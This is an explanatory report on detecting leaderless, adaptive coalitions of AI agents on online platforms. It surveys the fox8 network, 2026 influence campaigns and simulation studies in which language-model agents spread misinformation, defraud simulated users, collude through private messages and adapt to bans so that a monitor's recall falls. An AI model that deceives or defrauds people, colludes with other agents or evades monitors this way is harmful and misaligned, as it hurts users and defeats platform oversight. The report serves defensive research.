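# Detecting and defending against decentralised, adaptive groups of AI agents on online platforms

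## From single bots to leaderless groups of AI agents

An agent coalition is a group of AI agents, each running one or more accounts on an online platform, whose actions serve a shared goal. Much of the research literature calls these groups "AI swarms". The goal can be political, such as making a candidate look unpopular, or fraudulent. Such groups are a concern for social networks, marketplaces and wikis because these platforms treat the number of accounts that like, review or edit something as a sign of what separate people think. The people who try to find these groups, mostly platform security teams and university laboratories, have to infer which accounts belong together from the accounts' public activity and, if they work for the platform, some technical records.

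Work on detecting groups of AI agents grew out of an easier problem, detecting scripted bots. A scripted bot is an account that a program runs by fixed rules, such as posting a link every hour or reposting whatever another account posts. Fixed rules leave marks in the account's own history, such as a posting rate no person could keep up or the same sentence repeated forty times. An account-level detector looks for such marks and judges each account separately, as bot or human, malicious or benign. Botometer, a machine-learning tool from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, works this way. The approach only makes sense if a malicious account looks odd when examined alone, which was a reasonable assumption for crude spam bots.

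### The fox8 network

In mid-2023, as Twitter was becoming X, Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, and his colleagues searched the platform for bots that posted AI-written text. They found a network of accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams and called it "fox8", after one of the fake news websites it served. *How GenAI makes foreign influence campaigns on social media even worse*, an article by the Indiana researchers in Fast Company, puts the number of accounts at 1,140. The bots held realistic conversations with each other and with human users. According to Menczer's February 2026 account in Salon, this led X's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely, and the accounts gained real followers.

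The researchers found the accounts because the operators were careless. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and did not filter out its occasional refusals, so an account posing as a crypto enthusiast would post an apology citing OpenAI's content policy. Botometer could not distinguish the accounts from human ones, and neither could classifiers trained specifically to recognise AI-generated text.

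The Observatory on Social Media's own summary, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, reports the hopeful finding that coordination patterns among the accounts did give them away. This matters for everything that came later, but the researchers had already identified the network, so it is weaker evidence that a search for coordination would have found fox8 without the refusals as a starting point. Menczer believes the network was "only the tip of the iceberg", since a more careful programmer would filter out the refusals or use an open model without them. He may well be right, but we can't estimate how many operators avoided this mistake from a sample of those who made it.

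The next well-known case was more ambitious but no better hidden. In October 2024, researchers at Clemson University described at least 686 X accounts that used language models to write replies about American election races and had posted more than 130,000 times since that January (Adnkronos, citing NBC). Most had few followers, so they replied to popular political posts, where people would see them anyway. The researchers thought the operator was probably American.

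### Agents, coalitions and who is in charge

In a network like fox8, a language model wrote the words, and a simple script could have done everything else. An AI agent is a program in which a language model also chooses the actions. The agent takes in the current situation, picks a next step, carries it out with software tools such as a browser, reads the result and continues. If its posts get no attention, it can try something else rather than keep posting them as a scripted bot would.

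When several agents work toward one goal under central control, one operator or program assigns the tasks. In a decentralised, or leaderless, group, no member assigns tasks, and each agent acts on what it observes or hears from its peers. "Leaderless" describes only how the work is divided. Someone may still have chosen the goal, paid for the computing and started the agents, and whoever did so can be held responsible. Central control gives defenders a common cause to look for, such as a shared schedule or a text that every account receives. Cutting off the controller can stop the whole network, whereas removing one agent from a leaderless group leaves the others running.

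Coordination can also be explicit or tacit. Agents coordinate explicitly when they send each other messages, and tacitly when their behaviour lines up without direct messages because they share a goal or watch each other. Suppose two agents both aim to ruin a certain seller's reputation on a marketplace. A complaint about her appears, and both agents see it and join in. They have exchanged no messages, and from outside they look just like two annoyed customers. Agents have colluded without a leader in simulations. Leaderless coalitions need not be tacit, however, because their members can message each other constantly.

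The most developed description of what such a group might look like comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*. They define a malicious swarm by five traits:

- its agents keep persistent identities and memory;
- they coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses;
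- they operate with minimal human oversight;
- they can deploy across platforms.

The paper contrasts this with classic coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the platforms' term for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are connected. The classic kind relies on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Methods for catching it mostly look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, so the second trait weakens these methods most directly. The third weakens them more slowly, because the patterns a detector finds one month may be gone the next.

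The list does not include having no leader. The paper describes a single adversary operating thousands of personas, and it predicts hybrids in which agents adapt locally and synchronise from time to time with a central node. An agent in such a group would adjust its posts to its own audience, then pick up whatever had worked elsewhere when it synchronised. The paper says this blurs the line between command and emergent behaviour. It probably also means that a real coalition will show central control at some moments and none at others. A defender who classifies every group as either centrally controlled or leaderless will therefore get some of them wrong.

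*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with some of the same authors, published in October, treats the defining properties as matters of degree. It sorts AI-enabled influence operations into four levels. At the first, people use generative models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, many accounts keep up distinct personas, but people still direct them. At the third, agents respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper describes as speculative, agents also revise their intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves. Under this scheme, neither a flood of AI-written posts nor a set of fake accounts reposting central messages on a schedule is enough to make a swarm. The paper also warns against confusing coordination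 with autonomy, as press coverage tends to do.

### How to score a detector

Detection figures can easily mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are malicious, and somebody knows for certain which ones. That knowledge is the ground truth, and the share of malicious accounts, here 10%, is the base rate. The table compares two made-up detectors.

| | Flags nobody | Flags 160 accounts |
|---|---|---|
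| Malicious accounts flagged | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Ordinary accounts flagged | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Accuracy (share of all accounts judged correctly) | 90% | 88% |
| Precision (share of flagged accounts that are malicious) | undefined | 44% |
| Recall (share of malicious accounts flagged) | 0% | 70% |
| False-positive rate (share of ordinary accounts flagged) | 0% | 10% |

If 100 of 1,000 accounts are malicious, a detector that flags nobody is 90% accurate because it is right about the 900 ordinary accounts. The detector that catches 70 of the malicious accounts is less accurate because it also wrongly flags more than 70 ordinary ones. Accuracy is therefore close to useless here. Evaluators have to consider precision and recall together, along with the false-positive rate, because each false positive is a person who did nothing wrong.

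A low base rate reduces precision more than most people expect. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts are malicious, the second detector, unchanged, catches 7 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 others. Its precision drops from 44% to under 7%, which means it flags about fourteen ordinary users for every malicious account it catches.

On a live platform there is usually no ground truth for filling in such a table, which is why the fox8 refusals were so valuable. During the 2026 American midterm campaign, the monitoring company Cyabra examined about 168,000 accounts that discussed six races and classified some 19,300 of them, around 11%, as fake or coordinated, according to UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections*, which relays a New York Times report. If Cyabra's method wrongly flagged one ordinary account in twenty, roughly 7,500 of those 19,300 would be ordinary accounts, so readers need the false-positive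 rate to judge the 11% figure.

### What is documented and what is projected

In their October paper, Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They think the components exist and are getting cheaper, but they expect hybrid operations first, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and credible accounts while AI supplies volume and variation. Menczer, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, wrote in Salon that the threat "is no longer theoretical" and that the tactics are already in use. The two statements are compatible if his is read as a claim about tactics. The evidence from Fox8 shows AI-run personas that engage each other and win followers, but not agents that plan a campaign.

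The best evidence that things have moved beyond this is a New York Times report from September 2026, published in shortened form as The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents, built on openly downloadable Chinese models, which opened networks of fake accounts on several platforms and filled them with political posts. They said people had very little to do with running the agents day to day. If this is accurate, the campaigns belong at or near the third level of the ladder. However, much of the report relies on unnamed officials, and the other information available is less clear.

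Public information does not show which level the Iranian campaign reached. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* identifies it as the campaign Axios reported in August, when Meta took down a network on Facebook and Instagram. JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* gives Meta's figures of 35 accounts with more than 79,000 followers, and Meta called only some of the content AI-generated. A Greek report on the takedown in Proto Thema says human operators used AI tools for part of the material, including memes, and describes the tactics as not especially original. That sounds like the first or second level. Both this description and the "hundreds of agents" could be accurate, since the latter covers several campaigns and Meta can count only what happens on its own platforms.

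One of the Israeli cases is better documented because the company admitted to it. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, bought about 10,000 social media accounts and let agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek operate around 1,000 of them, some supporting Prime Minister Netanyahu and some opposing him. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, called this defensive research. According to the Israeli news site ynet (in Hebrew), he said the model itself had picked the topics and written the texts, and Meta said its automated systems had removed most of the accounts. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the accounts had limited success in engaging users.

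None of these reports documents how the agents coordinated. Officials told the Times that agents helped coordinate and distribute messages, but that description fits a central program issuing instructions as well as it fits agents watching each other. The security researchers who spoke to the newspaper thought the campaigns were still relatively primitive, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati daily. The case for autonomy has become considerably stronger during 2026, but these reports contain no clear example of hostile agents coordinating without a leader in the wild.

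The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 would have been an obvious occasion to use a leaderless group of AI agents. In mid-October officials were worried that foreign actors might use AI-planned campaigns against the vote, although Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that it was not clear they were doing so. The operation that drew a lot of attention in the last weeks was mostly human work. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how a Russian group known as Storm-1516 spread two fraudulent videos, probably made with AI, about a Senate candidate. A new account with few followers posted them, and 15 suspected bots shared the post at once. Some twelve hours later, three influencers with large followings brought one of the videos to a real audience, and it reached roughly 857,000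 views within a day.

After the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reported that, based on the available findings, foreign efforts appeared minimal overall and did not surge around election day. The article describes a Russian operation that used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 amplifying bots, but no campaign that AI agents ran by themselves. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, whom it quotes, points out that some attempts may come to light only much later. This caution applies especially to groups of agents designed to look unconnected.

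### Does any of it work?

Sceptics can cite a result reported in the *Science* paper itself. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, ran a large Twitter operation aimed at American voters. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

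Schroeder and colleagues reply in *Science* that the 2016 operation shows the limits of relying on people, who cost money, post at a human pace, and can test only so many variations. They argue that agents loosen all of these constraints. There is decent evidence that AI increases output. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that adopted generative AI. The site then published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of campaigns, whereas many researchers had expected a jump in sophistication. However, the October paper acknowledges that low-cost generation in experiments does not establish what a complete influence campaign would cost.

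The reply succeeds if the 2016 operation was limited by how much content it could produce, because AI removes that limit. But the 1% figure suggests that the operation struggled to reach people outside a small circle, and more content would not obviously solve that problem. Evidence from the midterms also suggests that reach is the limit. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles, CNA reported. In Cyabra's data, roughly one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, yet real users still accounted for 99.8% of views on X.

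Agents might get around this by befriending people instead of broadcasting to them. In a simulation by Menczer's group, infiltrating a community was by far the most effective of the tactics compared, and the patient individual conversation this takes used to be too expensive to do in bulk. The Iranian network's 79,000 followers could be an early sign of this approach, although Meta judged the engagement "meaningful but limited" and none of the network's approaches to public figures and media outlets led to the collaboration it wanted. So far there is good evidence that AI has made influence cheaper to produce, but little evidence that it has made influence more effective.

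Votes and opinions are also a narrow test. The Internet Research Agency wanted to sow distrust as well, which an election result would not measure. Some coalitions don't need to persuade anyone. Fox8 was selling crypto scams, and on a marketplace a few hundred fake reviews can raise a bad product's ranking before any customer reads them.

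## How leaderless groups coordinate and adapt in simulations

Public reports of AI-run campaigns do not show how the agents coordinated, so most of what researchers know about leaderless agent coalitions comes from simulated platforms. In these simulations, language models play both malicious and ordinary users. The researchers choose the coalition's members, so they know exactly which accounts belong to it, unlike on a live platform. They can also run the same campaign with and without a leader. The drawback is that the coalition is trying to deceive other language models rather than people.

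*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of leaderless and centrally controlled groups. It concludes that leaderless groups do more harm and that they adapt when a platform acts against them. Some parts of that conclusion are better supported than others.

### The simulated platform

The team used OASIS, an open-source simulator of platforms like Twitter and Reddit. At each time step, a recommendation system picks posts for the active users, a language model playing each user chooses an action (post, comment, like, repost, follow or do nothing), and the simulator updates the counts. The standard population had 900 benign and 100 malicious agents. Agents had on average a 2% chance of acting in any one step, so about 18 benign and two malicious agents were active at a time. Malicious agents could not post unusually often, because that would have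 made them trivially easy to catch. All agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and the team ran each experiment ten times.

The coalition had one of two tasks. In the misinformation task, it tried to get false news stories seen, liked and reposted. In the marketplace task, some malicious agents were sellers who could cut the quality of their goods without lowering the price. Others were buyers who bought from those sellers, rated them highly and gave honest competitors low ratings. Only the actions of benign agents counted as harm, such as reposting a false story or buying from a fraudulent seller, so a coalition could not raise its score just by liking its own posts.

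### One time step, with and without a leader

In the misinformation task, a member of a leaderless group goes through a cycle of five stages.

1. **Observe.** The agent receives a batch of recommended posts with their likes, reposts and comments, along with a running record of how the group's posts are doing.
2. **Recognise peers.** Markers show the agent which posts other members wrote or have already supported.
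3. **Act.** Nobody tells the agent what to do. It decides whether to support a peer's post, write its own or do something else. Because the group wants wide coverage, agents give priority to posts that have had little engagement.
4. **Reflect.** The agent compares its past actions with what then happened to the posts, and writes down at most five short, general lessons.
5. **Share.** Other members see these lessons when they next act, and the agent sees theirs.

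The paper includes one such decision from the start of a run. Agent 955 saw five of the group's false posts, including one of its own, and none had any likes. Neither it nor its peers had any lessons to share yet. Agent 955 wrote a new false post on a similar theme and followed another member of the group.

The third stage is different when the group has a leader. One agent reviews the whole group's progress, for instance which topics are getting little engagement, and picks sub-tasks such as promoting a certain type of post or targeting certain users. It broadcasts these to the active members, who carry them out.

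The members of the leaderless group coordinate explicitly. They know each other's posts, read a common record and exchange lessons, and somebody has to build and run the system that stores this information. The researchers also gave every malicious agent the same goal and told it which factors the recommendation system uses. The experiment is therefore evidence about coalitions whose members constantly share information, but it provides little evidence about agents that merely watch each other from a distance.

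### More harm without a leader

In both tasks the leaderless group did more harm, collecting more likes, reposts and comments from benign agents on its false stories and making more sales and profit on the marketplace. The misinformation result also held when the team replaced Qwen with Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. According to Ren and colleagues, the leaderless group did more harm because its agents tried a wider range of things and explored the platform more thoroughly, while agents under a leader started to behave alike.

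This is plausible, but the leader may simply have been bad at its job, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model had to read the state of a group of 100 and issue sensible orders, and any mistake went out to everyone. A result from a quite different setting suggests that the model's ability matters. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) put teams of language models in charge of defending a perimeter against drones and varied how much authority the model had over decisions. Giving a cheap model high authority raised breaches by 38 percentage points. A near-frontier model with high authority did no worse than the cheap model with low authority. If the same holds for influence campaigns, an operator with a strong model would lose much less by appointing a leader than the 2025 comparison suggests.

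Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the leaderless group from 1 to 100 agents, while holding constant its number of initial posts and total interactions. Misinformation spread more when these interactions were divided among many agents than when one agent performed them all. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, perhaps because its activity led the recommendation system to favour a few posts over the rest. The spread rose significantly with more than ten agents, but each additional agent then added less, so the effect levelled off well before groups became very large.

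In a preregistered experiment from August 2026, Usman and Williamson (*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*) found no reliable sign that a message is more convincing when it comes from many accounts. They put 12 honest agents through six rounds of discussion about platform policy. From the second round on, each honest agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones. In one condition, all the hostile posts came from a single account. In the other, they came from four accounts in rotation, each with its own version of the argument. The honest agents reported their position on a scale from −3 to +3.

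With four small models, the four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than the single account, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.125. With three larger models, they moved it 0.040 points less, and that interval also included zero. The result failed the study's preset test for a multi-account advantage.

The two studies' results are consistent if extra accounts help a coalition mainly by getting its posts in front of more users. Ren and colleagues fixed the group's total activity but let the recommendation system decide how many users saw it, whereas Usman and Williamson fixed the number of views. The comparison is still incomplete, because no honest agent in Usman and Williamson's 2026 experiment ever saw two hostile accounts agree in the same round, and visible agreement is one of the main things a coalition can fake. In one episode from Ren and colleagues' July 2025 study, a few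 malicious agents upvoted a false post and then cited its popularity as a reason to believe it.

The number of hostile agents may also matter less when they don't support each other's stories. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among agents, includes a meeting-scheduling task. Each hostile agent spreads a false claim about a different colleague, such as that she is away all week. More hostile agents generally made the group worse at scheduling, but belief in the false claims often stayed low in networks where any two agents were at most two links apart, because honest agents could check a claim with a neighbour.

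### Reactions to warning labels and bans

Ren and colleagues then tried three countermeasures. "Prebunking" gave benign agents general advice on spotting misinformation before they saw any. "Debunking" put a warning on every malicious post halfway through the run. For bans, GPT-4 periodically read a summary of each account's recent posts and comments, and any account it judged to be spreading misinformation could no longer act.

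After warning labels appeared, the malicious agents' written lessons focused more on making new posts and choosing words carefully, and the number of new posts rose far above that in runs without labels. After bans, the surviving agents behaved more subtly and sounded more like benign users, and the detector's recall gradually fell.

The paper concludes that traditional interventions fail because agents adapt, but its results are more favourable to the interventions than that. Labels worked best of the three. They slowed the spread of misinformation and stopped the fraudulent sellers' profits from growing, even though the agents adapted. However, this arm of the experiment assumed that the platform had found and labelled every bad post, which real defenders cannot yet do. The paper acknowledges that the result is therefore an upper bound. The estimate may also be too high because the warning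 on a post advised users not to like, share or comment on it, and the simulated users were language models trained to follow instructions, which makes them more likely than people to comply.

The agents adapted to bans, but they were prompted to do so. After each round, the researchers gave the surviving agents a list of the banned accounts with their recent actions and told them to avoid behaving in the same way. This shows that even a small model can use such feedback, but not that agents would seek it out on their own. The distinction may not matter much for a platform, since a human operator could give the same instruction.

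The detector's accuracy figures don't show how many malicious accounts it caught. Average accuracy declined steadily from 94.7% at the second round of checks to 91.3% at the tenth. With 10% of accounts malicious, flagging nobody would have scored 90%. At 91.3% accuracy, the detector made 87 errors per 1,000 accounts. It caught only 13 of the 100 malicious accounts if all 87 errors were misses, but 63 if 50 of the errors were benign users wrongly flagged. If earlier bans had already reduced the share of malicious accounts, the detector's performance was even weaker by comparison, because flagging nobody would have scored above 90%.

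GPT-4 judged each account separately, by the opinions it expressed. The decline is therefore evidence that an account-level detector becomes less effective when its targets learn to sound ordinary. The experiment did not test whether the same is true of a detector that looks for coordination between accounts.

In the study's one attempt to detect the malicious agents as a group, the researchers turned the agents' written reflections into numerical representations of their meaning, sorted all 1,000 users into 20 clusters and found one cluster that consisted mainly of malicious agents. They suggest that similar methods could support a defence, but a platform sees agents' posts, likes and follows, not their private reflections on strategy. The cluster may also partly reflect the wording of the prompt that the malicious agents were answering, which reminded them of their purpose.

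The most useful result for a defender may come from tests that removed some of the agents' abilities. Without reflection, the agents did less harm and adapted less. When they could still reflect but no longer saw each other's lessons, the group again got fewer likes and reposts after the labels were added. So part of the coalition's strength came from members sharing lessons, and stopping this weakened it even though every account stayed active.

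### A follow-up on financial fraud

Several of the same researchers next asked whether agents would cooperate to steal money. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added private messages to OASIS and built a test called MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench. It covers 28 types of fraud, from bogus investments to romance scams, and each one runs from a public post through a private conversation to a request for payment. Ten malicious agents worked among 100 benign ones, and every agent acted at every step. The malicious agents shared a goal, recognised each other's posts and could message each other privately. They had no leader, and each decided for itself whether to cooperate.

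The amount of fraud varied widely by model. Of the 16 models tested in the malicious role, DeepSeek-R1 did the most damage, defrauding 41% of the benign agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defrauded 17%, and no Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 model exceeded 4%. Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the main results of the July study, defrauded only 2%, so that study probably understates what a coalition of stronger agents could do. Capability does not fully explain the differences, since OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest general capability score but defrauded only 6%. Refusals also explain little of the variation, because almost every model complied with the task. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which often took no action.

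The researchers then removed only the private channel between the malicious agents. DeepSeek-R1's victims fell from 41% of the benign population to 17%, and the share of its private conversations that ended in a payment fell from 60.2% to 35.0%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Together with the July result on shared lessons, they suggest that communication is a large part of why a coalition is more dangerous than the same number of separate agents.

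Some of this cooperation left traces. In DeepSeek-R1's runs, 41% of victims had dealt with at least two malicious agents, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. Fellow group members commented on about 15% of R1's posts and 9% of V3's. Weaker groups often failed by needlessly repeating steps, which would also make them conspicuous. An AI evaluator found such repetition in 87% of the cases it examined for Qwen2.5-72B and 70% for GPT-4o, but only 9% for DeepSeek-R1. Posting more did not help much either. Qwen2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 (534 against 396) but defrauded only 2% of the population.

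The fraud rate depends as much on the model playing the victims as on the model playing the fraudsters. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of benign users when Qwen2.5-32B played them, 4% when Qwen2.5-72B did, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 itself did. The headline percentages therefore measure how well one model defrauds another, and nobody has established which model, if any, is as easy to defraud as the average person.

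Ren and colleagues tested warnings here too. With warnings, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 10% of the benign agents instead of 15%, but its success rate in private conversations rose from 45.8% to 50.0%. Ren and colleagues call the rise a dangerous signal that the agents had adapted to the warnings, but it is more likely to be noise. In different parts of the paper, the same model facing the same population without warnings defrauds 11%, 12%, 15% and 18% of the benign agents, and in one of those runs its success rate in private conversations also ended at 50.0%.

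Bans worked better, cutting the defrauded share from 15% to 3%. A monitor based on DeepSeek-V3 read the accounts' public posts and comments and removed suspicious accounts. It caught 74.5% of the malicious agents and never removed a benign one. In a separate test, the remaining malicious agents could study the public actions of each banned accomplice and adjust. Over five rounds, the monitor's average recall dropped from roughly 90% to about 75%, again without a false positive.

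This is clearer evidence of adaptation than the accuracy figures from July, because it reports recall and false positives separately, but it is still weak. With ten malicious agents, a drop of 15 points is only one or two agents. The monitor's recall was already about 75% in the main experiment, where the agents did not have this chance to adapt. Finding no false positives among 100 benign accounts is also consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which would be unworkable on a platform where one account in a thousand is malicious.

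A defence that needed no detector did about as well as bans. When the researchers encouraged benign agents to warn each other about scams, in public and in private, the share defrauded fell from 15% to 2%. The defence worked nearly as well when only half of the benign agents took part.

### Is it enough to know one's teammates?

Both of these studies gave the agents a channel to talk to each other. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) asked how much coordination appears with less than that. They simulated a political campaign with 50 Llama 3.3 70B agents. Ten were campaign agents, assigned to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The team ran each of three conditions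 three times, with 50 steps per run.

In the first condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private discussion every five steps to review the campaign's performance, and each agent made three recommendations. A separate program, the "orchestrator", merged these into a ranked list of five strategies and sent it to all the agents.

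| | Goal only | Known teammates | Discussion and orchestrator | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Density of the network among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of the posts they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of original posts with the campaign hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | – |
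| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
| Average size of the cascade a post set off | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as collective discussion. This is true of the network the agents formed among themselves, where the second and third conditions gave practically identical results, but less so of amplification and reach. Knowing teammates accounted for 0.03 of the 0.07 rise in repost overlap between the first and third conditions, 0.05 of the 0.12 rise for the hashtag, and 0.27 of the 0.44 rise for reposts by ordinary agents. The rest of the improvement, roughly half, came only with the discussion and the orchestrator.

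It is also somewhat unclear what the second condition tested. The main text says that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says that the prompt for this condition added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the basic one. If the appendix is right, the agents were given a list of teammates and also asked to work with them, so the result can't show what effect the list alone would have had.

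The first condition deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it is the closest thing in these studies to tacit coordination. The campaign agents did not know who their teammates were and had no way to communicate with them. They found each other by looking for posts that served the goal. Although they made up only a fifth of the population, 82% of their reposts were of each other's posts, and their reposts overlapped more than twice as much as those of ordinary agents. This is encouraging for defenders, because it means that agents can leave a common trace even when they exchange no messages.

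It is unclear how large the trace would be in practice, because some of the similarity comes from the design of the experiment. The ten campaign agents shared a model, a set of instructions and a hashtag, while the ordinary agents had 40 different profiles. Real supporters of a candidate also repost the same things, so a fairer test would compare the campaign agents with sincere enthusiasts.

Several of the reported significance tests also need some caution, because they treat pairs of agents or individual posts as independent observations, although agents within a run influence each other and there were only three runs per condition. Usman and Williamson avoided this problem by counting each complete set of matched runs as one observation, and warned against using thousands of generated posts to inflate statistical power.

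### Does central control ever do better?

The third condition in the networked-agents study comes closest to supporting central control. It scored highest on most measures, including hashtag use, reposts by ordinary agents and cascade size, although cascades ran slightly deeper when the agents only knew their teammates. The orchestrator, a central program, compiled the members' own proposals but did not assign tasks to individuals, so it was not fully a leader. Agents in this condition also received regular performance summaries, which the others did not. The advantage could therefore come from the orchestrator, the discussion or the summaries, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

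The largest recent simulation used central guidance throughout. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran campaigns with 1,000 operator agents among 10,000 simulated civilians, using the newer and larger model Gemma 4 31B. A "manager", which never posts, reads the state of the campaign and sends private guidance to the operators, who still choose their own actions. It can revise the guidance after assessing progress, so adaptation happens partly at the centre. This resembles the hybrids that the *Science* paper predicted.

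The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, a campaign against public institutions lowered the civilians' average trust by 0.336 points more than in the paired runs. A campaign that promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects moved each by about 0.13 points. These numbers depend on the simulator's assumptions, because a fixed formula converts an AI judge's rating of each post into a change of opinion. The results show that a centrally guided group can function at this scale. Olejnik and colleagues did not run a leaderless version, so the results don't show whether the manager helped.

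No 2026 study appears to have repeated the 2025 comparison on a social platform with stronger models. In October, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still listed a comparison of centrally coordinated accounts, adaptive multi-agent systems and hybrid campaigns as future work. The claim that leaderless groups are more harmful therefore rests mainly on one experiment with small models, and the results of the networked-agents study slightly favour the opposite view. A better test would give both groups the same capable model and information, and change only whether one member assigns the tasks. Its results would also have to include how many users saw each group's posts, because a difference in reach could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in coordination.

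## Why finding a group is harder than judging an account

A real platform has to infer from behaviour which accounts belong to a coalition, and this is hard for several reasons when the group has no leader.

A decentralised group has no command channel that an investigator could trace to all its accounts. An investigator who has identified one member still has to work out which other accounts belong with it, and 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs. The members may exchange messages, but probably somewhere the platform can't see. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that organisations increasingly run their agents side by side without being able to look inside each other's models. A realistic detector therefore has to rely on outward behaviour, and often has access to only part of it.

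Each member can also look ordinary. A coalition of 1,000 agents can ruin a seller's rating with one complaint each, and no platform bans people for a single complaint. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out reconnaissance together, identifies a gap in current research: how to detect harmful groups whose members each comply with policy. Tools that recognise AI-written text don't fill this gap, because they assess one message at a time. They also have limited reliability on short posts in several languages, according to *TeleTwin* (2026).

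The defender doesn't know how many members the group has. A group of 50 is visible only if its members are strongly tied to each other, whereas weak ties may be enough to reveal a group of 5,000. The defender has to search for both, and each additional size adds another opportunity for a false alarm. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested detection methods on data from 26 known influence operations, scoring them by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. In the networks where the paper's theory predicted easy detection, a search procedure that knew the group's size had a median F1 between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on how the researchers defined chance. A procedure that had to find the size itself scored between 0.17 and 0.35. The procedures also differed in other ways, so the unknown size may not explain the whole gap.

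A group's membership changes as the platform bans accounts and new ones replace them. Evidence about a pair of accounts accumulates only while both are active. If a group replaces a random half of its members every month, only about a quarter of the original pairs remain after the first month. A detector that needs several months of shared history for a pair will rarely have it.

Accounts can behave alike without any contact or common plan. Thousands of people may post the same joke within minutes of a televised debate. Researchers call this organic synchronisation, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends, memes and hashtag cascades as examples. People who ask the same chatbot to draft a complaint may also get similar sentences. Accounts that do coordinate may do so honestly, as a fan club or a union does. *Coordinated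 Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes the task of telling authentic from inauthentic coordination as "still largely unsolved".

### False alarms among ten million accounts

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a coalition, and a detector catches 90% of the coalition's accounts. The number of ordinary accounts it flags depends on its false-positive rate.

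| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Even a 1% false-positive rate here means flagging about 111 ordinary users for every member. To reach 90% precision, the detector can wrongly flag only one ordinary account in 100,000. Verifying such a low rate would also be hard. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would have to run the detector on about 300,000 accounts known to be ordinary without a single false alarm.

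Looking for groups doesn't remove the problem, because the errors also come in groups. If a detector mistakes a fan club of 1,000 people for a coalition, it adds 1,000 false positives at once.

### Why weak evidence is hard to pool

An obvious response is to combine evidence from many accounts. Suppose each account gets a suspicion score that averages zero for ordinary accounts and 0.2 for members of the group, with a standard deviation of one in both cases. We can learn almost nothing from a single account's score, since about 42% of members would score below the ordinary average.

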